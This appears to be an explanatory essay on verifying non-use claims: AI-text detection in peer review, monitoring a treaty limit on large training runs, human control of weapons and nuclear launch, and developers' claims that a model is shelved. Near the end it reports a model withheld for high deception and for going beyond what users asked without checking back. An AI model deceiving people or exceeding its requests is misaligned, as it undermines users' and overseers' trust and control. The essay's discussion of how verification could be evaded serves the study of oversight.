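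Text can provide strong evidence against a claim of non-use. A review that contains both of ICML's planted phrases almost certainly contains words from a language model, even if the reviewer denies it. Without a planted marker, the verifier needs more than one flagged passage. NeurIPS required papers in its 2026 position paper track to be substantially human-written and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. It rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, mainly because of their Pangram scores. In 22 cases, Pangram had flagged at least half of the text and the authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing.

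The organizers first ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none scored 50% or more. With Pangram's usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored at least 90%, compared with 12.7% for passages of about 100 words. They used the shorter passages, which overstate AI use less but also miss more of it. This was sensible given the harm of a false accusation, but the number of violations they found depends partly on the passage length they chose.

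A "human-written" label is much less informative. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that AI rewrote an abstract, and Pangram labels it human-written. At the miss rates that Nakajima and Mizuno found, the chance should fall to about 6% if the suspected model is GPT-5, but only to about 44% if it is Muse-Glimmer. The verifier seldom knows which model to suspect. The verifier also can't measure the miss rate on the texts being checked without knowing which of them involved AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports this problem with university applications.

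Checking more texts helps only up to a point. If a newspaper's last 1,000 articles all pass, the rule of three puts the share of AI-written articles below about 0.3% if the detector catches every one, or below about 1.5% if it catches only one in five.

Even a correct flag may not show that the newspaper itself used AI. Russell and colleagues describe an article that Pangram labelled human-written but that contained an apparently AI-generated quotation. The reporter had probably received it from a source. If the newspaper promises only that its own staff do not write with AI, a quotation from a source does not break that promise.

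Text provides the least evidence of AI used for research, analysis or decisions. A reviewer can ask a model whether a proof is correct, reject the paper because of the answer, and then write the whole review without AI. An editor can use a model to choose which stories to cover, and a reporter can use one to search thousands of leaked documents. In each case AI may have changed the outcome, but a person wrote the text, so a detector would be right to label it human-written.

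To check these uses, a verifier needs evidence of how the person worked. For another 123 papers, NeurIPS let authors appeal by supplying a version history that showed their work before and after they used AI. A version history can show that an argument existed before a model edited it, but not that the authors thought of it without a model's help. Russell and colleagues suggest that reporters log their AI use as they write. A log could cover research as well as writing, but a reporter could leave out any use they wanted to hide.

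## States that say they are not training a large model

A reporter can use a model on a phone and leave no sign of it in the article. But training a very large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Researchers who want states to limit such training therefore propose tracking the chips.

No treaty limits the size of training runs yet, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has published a detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that computers perform. Between 50 and 100 models had passed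 that size by mid-2025. The draft measures computing power in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. On its assumptions, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in training, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about 12 days.

### Four parts of one claim

A state that joined would in effect be claiming that it is running no prohibited large-scale training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues) divides checking this claim into four parts. First, the jobs the state declares must be what it says they are, so that a job declared as weather forecasting is not training a model. Second, those jobs must be within the rules, which for this ban mostly means adding up the operations they use. Third, they must account for all the chip time in known data centres. Fourth, there must be no hidden data centres.

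A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors would detect 95% of falsely described jobs and 90% of undeclared jobs at known sites, but only 30% of hidden sites, the whole system would have about a 30% chance of catching the state, and better sensors in the known data centres would not raise it.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover every part of the claim:

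| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Readiness | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each job | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Replacing 4 million insecure chips could cost $120 billion |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Engineers still have to design the devices and a way to analyse the data | The best version requires new hardware next to the chips |
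| Analogue sensors | Power, heat and similar measurements | Several technical problems remain unsolved | Small errors could require a sensor for every chip, or millions in all |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff members' accounts | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
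| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people need little new technology, and large AI projects involve a lot of people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If 200 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. A government can lower the chance of a report by choosing loyal staff, watching them closely and telling most of them very little. AI that does more of the engineering would further reduce the number of people who need to know.

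To make reporting safer, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office the verifier controls, so that a visit would not identify a whistleblower. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Oxford University's Harack, Trager and colleagues consider evidence from staff useful but too unreliable to be the only basis for an agreement. That seems right for a small secret project in a country that punishes leaks severely.

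### What a signed report proves

Attestation, a signed hardware report of which software a machine is running, works in four steps. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and vouches for a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint called the measurement, before running it. The verifier then sends the machine a new random number, and the chip signs a report containing the number and the measurement. The number keeps the machine from reusing a report made before someone changed the software. Finally, the verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.

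Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses attestation to protect people's data. An iPhone can send a request to Apple's servers when it needs a larger model than it can run itself. Apple records measurements of the servers' software in a public log, and the phone encrypts the request so that only servers whose attestation reports match the log can read it. The phone only has to check the servers that handle its request, so the reports would not reveal whether Apple had another hall of servers running something else.

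A treaty inspector would need to know about that other hall and which jobs the approved software had run, because an operating system can run a training job as easily as any other. Baker and colleagues suggest system software that signs a certificate for every job, recording its code, input data and output. A host could delete an incriminating certificate, so the chip would also keep a count of certificates that the host could not reduce. If a chip had issued 5,000 certificates and the host handed over 4,999, the inspector would know that one was missing. The software would also have to recognise a model in the chip's memory even if the host had disguised it, which is an open research problem.

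To prove by attestation that it is not training a large model, a state must provide a list of all its chips, every certificate from each one, and an explanation for any period when a chip reported nothing, since the chip may have been switched off or running other software. One remedy is to build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a licence, which the verifier grants only after receiving the certificates. Even a hidden chip would then soon become useless. But this works only for chips built that way, and whoever issued the licences could cripple another country's computers.

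Today's chips are probably not secure enough for rival states to rely on. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security component with a high official rating. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features on its own chips and those of its competitor AMD. A host that owns the building can also physically tamper with the hardware, so inspectors would need seals, cameras or visits as well. The technology is already useful where the parties trust each other more. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

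### Watching the chips from outside

Two rival countries could agree more easily on separate monitoring devices than on new features inside the AI chips, because they could inspect the devices or build them together. The devices could be slower than the chips, so older, simpler manufacturing methods would be enough. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce and install the devices in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

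Network taps can help distinguish training from use because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to it, whereas separate groups of chips that answer users' questions send each other much less. A tap could keep only a sample of this traffic, since a connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Taps between individual chips would show more, but the traffic there is roughly ten times as heavy. Nobody has yet shown how to prove from such recordings that a data centre ran only the declared job.

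*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (ICML 2026) proposes instead that the verifier hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre. The host would later have to show that its declared jobs correspond to the hashed traffic. A secret training run needs data to enter and something useful to leave, and the declared jobs could not explain that traffic unless the host had hidden it in harmless-looking data. The method applies only to known data centres, and the paper explicitly excludes hidden ones.

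Power meters and heat sensors show how heavily the chips are being used, but their readings are difficult to convert into a number of operations. An AI chip may use less than 1% of its capacity or about 90%, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. Power use also varies with the type of arithmetic, the traffic to memory and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that variation equals the work of 1,000 to 2,000 chips.

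Inspectors could instead make training impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, suggests linking chips with fast connections in groups of, for example, 128, and giving each group only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry text to and from users, but not the updates that groups would need to exchange to train a model together. This would require physical access and small changes to existing equipment, but no access to the host's code. It suits a high limit on training compute better than the draft treaty's low one, because a single group of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about three months.

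### Re-running the declared jobs

Re-running part of a declared job tests the host's description more directly. During training, engineers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, runs the declared code on the declared data from there, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The verifier can't require an exact match, because the same training code can give slightly different results each time.

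The host would not want a rival to see its model or data. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that the two sides build and guard a neutral data centre together. The host would hand over hashes of its records as it worked, which would keep the records secret but prevent the host from changing them later without detection. It would then load the records themselves into the neutral data centre, where a program that both sides had examined would run the test and report the result.

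A data centre that runs 100,000 chips for 30 days uses 72 million chip-hours, which its host might declare as a million segments of 72 chip-hours each. If inspectors re-run 300 segments chosen at random and all of them match, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the segments are false. The re-runs take only 21,600 chip-hours, or 30 chips for a month. But 1% of the total is 720,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for a month, which is enough for two and a half of the training runs that the draft treaty would ban. Inspectors would have to re-run about 770 segments to lower that limit to the size of one banned run.

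Inspectors can reduce sampling error by re-running more segments. It is harder to establish how much chip time the host spent on a job, because a match shows only that the job gives the declared result. If the host ran a job once and declared it twice, every segment would match and half of the declared time would be free for something else. Inspectors can look for duplicates, but it is harder to tell whether a host has tuned its software better than they realise. Suppose they assume that its chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed and conclude that the declared jobs needed the whole month. If the chips reach 50%, the jobs take 24 days, which leaves six days, or 14.4 million chip-hours, for secret work. That is 20 times as much as the sampling could have missed.

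Inspectors could assume the highest speed anyone is likely to achieve, but then an honest host with less skilled engineers would seem to have unexplained computing time. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such hosts technical help, which would also lower their electricity bills. A rival government might not want to improve the other side's AI engineering, although the gain would be limited.

A host could also forge its records by joining pieces of different training runs. Nearly every segment would then match, and a random sample would probably miss the few joins. Inspectors can check all the segments for abrupt changes in the model, using a test that takes little compute. They can also require the host to start from random values and use its data in a random order, which makes it harder to construct a plausible history backwards from a finished model. Researchers have tested these defences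 in only a few experiments, and a random order is impossible when the model generates its own data during training.

### Looking for hidden data centres

None of these methods works on chips that inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret buildings. This is easier because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. As with uranium, inspectors would compare the amount produced with the amount they could locate.

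Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so a state could not falsely report chips as broken and keep using them.

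The main gap in these accounts is chips already sold, because sales records show the first buyer but not always the current owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret project that gathered 1% of the lower figure would have the 1,000 chips that could break the ban in 12 days.

Checking a chip's location can be fairly simple once someone knows the chip exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares several methods, including visits, export documents and a test in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. However, if someone extracts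 the chip's secret key, another device near the server can answer in its place.

Inspectors can look for the chips that are missing from the accounts in satellite images, electricity records and intelligence reports. Scher and colleagues are confident about large sites and much less so about small ones:

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the banned size | Do satellite images help? | How hard the site is to find |
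|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes | Easy |
| 10,000 | About a day | Yes | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | No | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | No | Challenging |

A large cluster is hard to hide mostly because of the electricity it uses. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, which requires power lines that a satellite can photograph. A state could hide that demand by putting the chips in a plant that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs only 0.7 megawatts, which would not stand out at an ordinary factory. A state could also build underground or underwater, but that takes specialists, any of whom could inform on the project.

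Once a site looks suspicious, inspectors have to go inside, where racks of servers and cooling equipment make a large data centre obvious. The draft allows challenge inspections, but under Article III an Executive Council must approve them. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and would act by consensus. Read on its own, this article would let either country block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it.

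### Why the experts disagree about feasibility

Harack and colleagues say that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart consider many agreements on AI feasible to verify even if states needed them very soon. Scher and colleagues argue that their treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states adopted it now.

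These groups largely agree about the technology. They all expect the better methods to need further work, and Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they review will take years of research. The groups differ more in what they would ask states to accept in the meantime. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty might cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies, and that verification must not expose it. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors make up for missing technology by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras.

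The draft treaty has the most demanding requirements. Inspectors would have continuous access to registered data centres. Any training run above 10^22 operations, a hundredth of the banned size, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Officials could examine all its code and data under supervision. If they could not determine what some chips were doing, the host would have to switch those chips off. Inspectors can already verify that a chip has no power, so a state willing to switch off enough chips would not have to wait for better sensors.

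Much of this optimism therefore depends on politics. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the ways to verify and enforce such agreements, but it examines only their technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. As a political concession, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sites that matter for national security. This could weaken verification, because a government that wanted to cheat would probably choose one of those sites.

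The groups also mean different things by a large training run. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in verification for runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about ten times as many operations as the draft treaty allows, so their conclusion doesn't show that anyone could enforce the draft's lower limit.

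### A limit that becomes easier to break

Distributed training, in which chips in several places train one model together, would let a state avoid large sites. The draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100s, and 63 such groups contain 1,008 chips. If they could work together at half the usual efficiency, they would reach the banned size in just over three weeks. The draft forbids connecting exempt groups for this purpose, but inspectors would still have to detect violations. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will lose little efficiency, and accept that verification would then have to cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart also warn that inspectors may have to monitor relatively small sites.

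Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, it would be 27 times smaller after three years. Sixteen H100s, which would now take two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, could then train an equally capable model in about 27 days without registering with anyone. The ban would have failed in its purpose even if inspectors could verify perfectly that nobody had exceeded the limit.

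Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot hold back a given ability forever. They would use it to monitor the most advanced models so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so they would also ban research into more efficient training. States would then have to show that they are not working on certain ideas, which take up no space and draw no power. Scher and colleagues expect this to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work.

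*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how chip monitoring could support a research ban. Inspectors who review the code of a large declared training run might notice a forbidden new method, even if its inventors had developed it on secret computers. But they would learn nothing if the state also trained the model in secret. Efficient methods make secret training more likely because they shrink the data centre that the state has to hide.

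Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, the model typically spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does when serving the public. A verifier who looks only at traffic and power could mistake one for the other. The draft treaty focuses on training and allows existing models to keep running, partly because in August 2025 it was not clear that they could speed up AI research much. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so a verifier might also have to check what a permitted model is working on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

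Chips outside data centres are also hard to track. The graphics processors in home computers are too numerous and too widely owned for a register like the one in the draft treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips, but Harack and colleagues describe the best home processors as nearly as capable. If algorithms keep improving, someone could eventually train a dangerous model on enough home processors. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor people's own computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

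## Human control of weapons and nuclear launch

Governments have made or discussed two promises to keep people in control of weapons: that no weapon will select and attack targets without human control, and that AI will not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Inspectors checking a limit on AI training can at least count chips, but they would have nothing similar to count for these promises, because the same drone can attack with or without a human decision.

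### What governments have promised

Seven nuclear-armed states have said, in varying language, that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. They are the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. The other two nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea.

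The wording of a commitment to human control affects what a verifier would have to check. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) discusses a 2022 promise by France, the United Kingdom and the United States to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical" to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. An American official later asked China and Russia to match it, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's account of their meeting. The 2022 promise would cover software that judges whether a radar signal is a missile, but a government could give that task to AI without contradicting the 2024 statement, which covers only the final decision.

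None of these statements is a treaty, and New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that agreement may be easier to reach on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear questions.

Governments agree less about conventional weapons. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not rule out any weapon. Gubrud and Altmann complained in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that the directive did not explain what selecting a target involves. An operator might have to place a cursor on the target or only say "go".

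On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Three weeks later, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Earlier drafts had used the word "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that both were dropped after Russia objected. Løvold's newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, also says that the conference did not commit to binding rules. Any one country can block a decision in this forum, so Russia or the United States could also block the final text.

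The arguments in Geneva that Løvold described were about legal force, not how to check compliance. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, is struck by how small a part verification plays in this debate compared with earlier arms control. The most direct official view Altmann cites comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up. The commission called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended looking for ways to verify it.

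### Why an inspection before combat proves little

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors could look for gun mounts and bomb bays on machines with no room for a pilot. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban because about 40 countries already have armed drones. A ban on autonomous attack would let countries keep those drones but forbid using them to attack autonomously. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could treat a single SS-20 as proof of a violation, but finding an armed drone would not prove that a country had violated a ban on autonomous attack.

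A weapon's forbidden autonomous mode may be "just a setting", as Kallenborn (2025) puts it in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*. A drone with neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator is presumably autonomous, but a drone with a link may be able to attack without using it. Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armies would consider that far too intrusive, and even well-documented, undisguised code is hard to interpret. Even if inspectors read the code and found no autonomous mode, the army could load a different version the next day.

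Attestation could show which software a drone was running during an inspection, but the inspectors need to know what it runs in combat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building tamper-resistant devices into military systems. A device that only reports on the software would help until the state stopped the reports, which it could do at any time. The paper argues that this arrangement might still be stable if each side wanted the reports to continue and could retaliate if the other stopped them. A device that enforced the rule would give a stronger guarantee, but a general would have to trust it not to block a lawful order to fire, and an enemy would have a strong reason to try to hack it.

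Inspectors might have more success with development programmes. Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which a state would find hard to hide. This is probably true of a coordinated swarm designed to attack ships. It is less convincing for simple weapons, since Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

### Checking a strike afterwards

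Gubrud and Altmann propose requiring a human decision for every attack and checking afterwards that someone made it. The state would keep a detailed record of each attack and give an international treaty organization only the record's hash. The hash reveals no tactics, but it prevents the state from changing the record undetected.

The physicist Richard Garwin proposed this use of cryptography in 1990 for declarations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). At 32 bytes each, the hashes in a register of a million attacks would take up 32 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs.

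In an invented example of how the scheme would work, a drone fires a missile at a truck at 14:32, and the other side alleges that no person chose the target.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:32:04 | The operator selects the truck and orders the attack. The console saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and identity codes for the operator and the commander |
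| Immediately afterwards | A "glass box", a sealed device of openly published design, calculates the hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order |
| 14:32:06 | The missile launches. A second glass box on the drone stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data |
| 14:32:07 | The console sends its hash and time stamp to the drone, which stores them too |
| At the next inspection | The treaty organization downloads the hashes from both boxes and checks that the boxes work |
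| Months later | The organization asks for the original records, recalculates the hashes and compares them |

Altmann would delay the last step until the information no longer matters to the fighting, though probably not much longer than a year. The organization could choose attacks at random or in response to a complaint.

If the hashes match, the state did not write the record after hearing the complaint. The times show that the order came before the launch and could therefore have caused it. The console's code on the drone shows that the two were in contact around the time of the attack. Together, these facts would be strong evidence against the allegation, much stronger than a general's assurance. If the state cannot produce the record, the organization can only say that it could not confirm human control, because the record may have been lost in the war.

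### What the record would leave open

An operator who approves whatever the computer suggests also produces a valid record. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to distinguish fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. The record would help enforce this in extreme cases. If it showed that an operator approved 60 targets in three minutes, an average of three seconds each, inspectors could reasonably conclude that the operator had not exercised judgement. But a video of someone looking at a screen for a minute does not show what they were thinking. The software suggesting the targets might not run on the drone, so OpenAI's cloud-only rule for the Pentagon does not guarantee that a person judges each target.

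The scheme also depends on every weapon having a glass box. An unregistered drone would leave no hash, and inspectors would learn of its attack only if somebody saw it and could identify its owner. Kallenborn suggests looking for outside evidence of autonomy, such as reactions too fast for a person or too many drones for the available operators. If 300 drones attacked separate targets within a minute and each decision took a person ten seconds, the state would need 50 operators, and inspectors could ask for records from 50 consoles. Drones flying pre-programmed routes could produce a similar pattern, though they would not adapt to events as an autonomous swarm would.

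Wreckage can provide better evidence. A crashed drone almost certainly acted alone if it had no means of receiving commands, and probably didn't act alone if it lacked a chip suited to AI. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, so investigators would often learn nothing. But armies now lose drones in huge numbers. Suppose investigators recovered one in 20 of a state's autonomous drones and could read the software on one in ten of those. Each drone would have a 0.5% chance of exposing the state. The chance of exposure would be about 5% if the state used ten such drones, and more than 99% if it used 1,000. Forensic work could therefore reveal widespread use of autonomous attack even if it missed most individual cases.

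A state could also forge the record from the start, because a hash shows only that a file has not changed since the glass box sealed it. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The forger would have to work quickly, because the false record must exist before the missile launches. Faking a matching video of an operator's hands in a few seconds would have been very hard in 2013, but AI video generation has made it easier. A less technical fraud would be to have a real person at the console press the button whenever the computer displayed an instruction to do so. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

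Honest states could also have trouble proving compliance. A drone that explodes on impact destroys its own glass box, so Altmann proposes sending its data to the control station beforehand and storing both hashes there. Inspectors would then lose the separate evidence from the weapon. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones, many of them expendable, so this would be common. An enemy could also jam the radio link just after the operator gave the order, so that the console's code never reached the drone and a lawful attack looked suspicious.

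Eleven years after the original paper, Altmann still described the scheme as a concept that needed development and testing. Altmann argues that it would be cheap because armies already record their remote-controlled attacks. This is plausible for large drones but less so for ones that cost a few hundred dollars. A more recent paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), calls for verification by several countries instead of self-checking, and proposes monitoring the computing power that states use to develop military AI. Such monitoring might reveal a large new targeting model, but it would not show whether a person approved a particular attack.

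### AI in nuclear command

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch would have to be verified in advance, because a single violation could start a nuclear war. But governments have good reason to hide the systems that control launch from each other, since an enemy who understood them might be able to disable them. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. The public learned about it only after the country had collapsed, and experts still disagree about how much of it was automatic.

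Even an inspector with full access would have trouble deciding what counts as a violation. Historically, keeping a human "in the loop" has meant that people "verify and analyze" information from warning and communication systems and then make the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. AI could take over most of the analysis without taking over the decision. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning. Software estimates a 97% probability of an attack and ranks three possible responses, and the president picks the first. A person has made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but the software may have largely determined it.

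Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into nuclear command. He warns that leaders may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options". Under stress, they may also trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. The human-in-the-loop principle has no agreed definition and no accountability mechanism. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) likewise finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control".

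A government could measure its officers' automation bias by inserting false warnings into exercises. If the officers accepted 19 out of 20 false warnings from the software, their control would be mostly nominal. But the government would be unlikely to share that result with a rival, who would learn how to provoke a mistaken launch or make an attack look like a false alarm.

Kimball proposes a formal commitment to human control, preferably binding, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Kimball also wants states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. This last proposal could do the most for human control, because leaders with several hours to decide can question the software's analysis, which they mostly can't do in ten minutes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that states limit themselves,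 because an agreement would be hard to verify. A state has some reason to do this whatever its rivals do, since a mistaken launch by its software would bring retaliation on its own cities.

### The Biological Weapons Convention as a test

Supporters of unverified rules can point to several that states have mostly kept. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers. None of these bans has compliance measures. They argue that a declared ban on autonomous weapons would likewise set a standard and give states time to work out detailed limits. It would also let states make violations a domestic crime and oblige soldiers to report them.

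The opposing argument is that fear of cheating makes honest states cheat as well, because a state that obeys a ban could lose a war to one that secretly keeps a decisive weapon. Altmann considers verification a prerequisite for arms control for this reason, although he helped to write the list of bans that work without it. The two views are compatible if the need for verification depends on the weapon's military value. An army loses little by giving up blinding lasers, but a drone that reacts in a fraction of a second, or keeps attacking after the enemy jams its radio, could decide a battle. Doubts about verification also make treaties harder to ratify. They helped to defeat the nuclear test ban in 1999 in the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. Altmann adds that governments sometimes use such doubts as a pretext when they don't want a treaty.

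The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers weapons that could kill many people, is a test case for both arguments. It opened for signature in 1972 and prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

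States sometimes accept limits they cannot check, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they joined the convention. But as sceptics fear, a state can join and then cheat. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after about two decades of violations.

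The convention has still had some effect. More than 180 states belong to it, and none openly claims a right to biological weapons. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme, which probably made it harder for the military to plan and train with the weapons. Most members appear to have complied, but without inspections nobody can say how many did. Many governments doubted that the weapons were useful. The United States had given up its own in 1969, before the treaty existed, so its compliance is weak evidence that states would give up a weapon they wanted.

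The lack of inspectors also harms innocent states. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could have examined the claim and cleared the accused. The United States had itself rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

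This history is discouraging for a ban on autonomous weapons that relies on trust alone, because armies want these weapons more than most of them wanted biological weapons. But a violator has to use autonomous weapons in battle to gain much from them, and battles leave wreckage, video and witnesses, whereas the Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons stockpile. A ban that included engagement records would therefore be easier to enforce than the Biological Weapons Convention, even with gaps in those records. The promise to keep nuclear launch under human control would be at least as hard to verify as the convention, but a state would gain less by breaking it. A leader who secretly let software decide on a launch would give up personal control of the country's most dangerous weapons, and would have to reveal the arrangement to deter an enemy with it.

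## AI developers that say a model is not in use

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. The assessors may see records they could use to test a developer's claim that it has shelved a model, restricted it to named users or stopped using it internally.

### "Not released" does not mean "not used"

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when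 we ship it". Her statement is about safety, so it would still be true if OpenAI's engineers kept using the model under supervision.

OpenAI would have had a reason to use GPT-6.1 Astra itself. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, and a research laboratory has plenty of work of that kind.

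In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing the model's hacking ability. It gave them access so that they could secure their software, an arrangement Epoch AI described in a review that June. The restriction applied to customers, so it was not a promise that Anthropic's own staff would not use the model. Also in June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A restriction on one named model can therefore leave a similar model available under another name.

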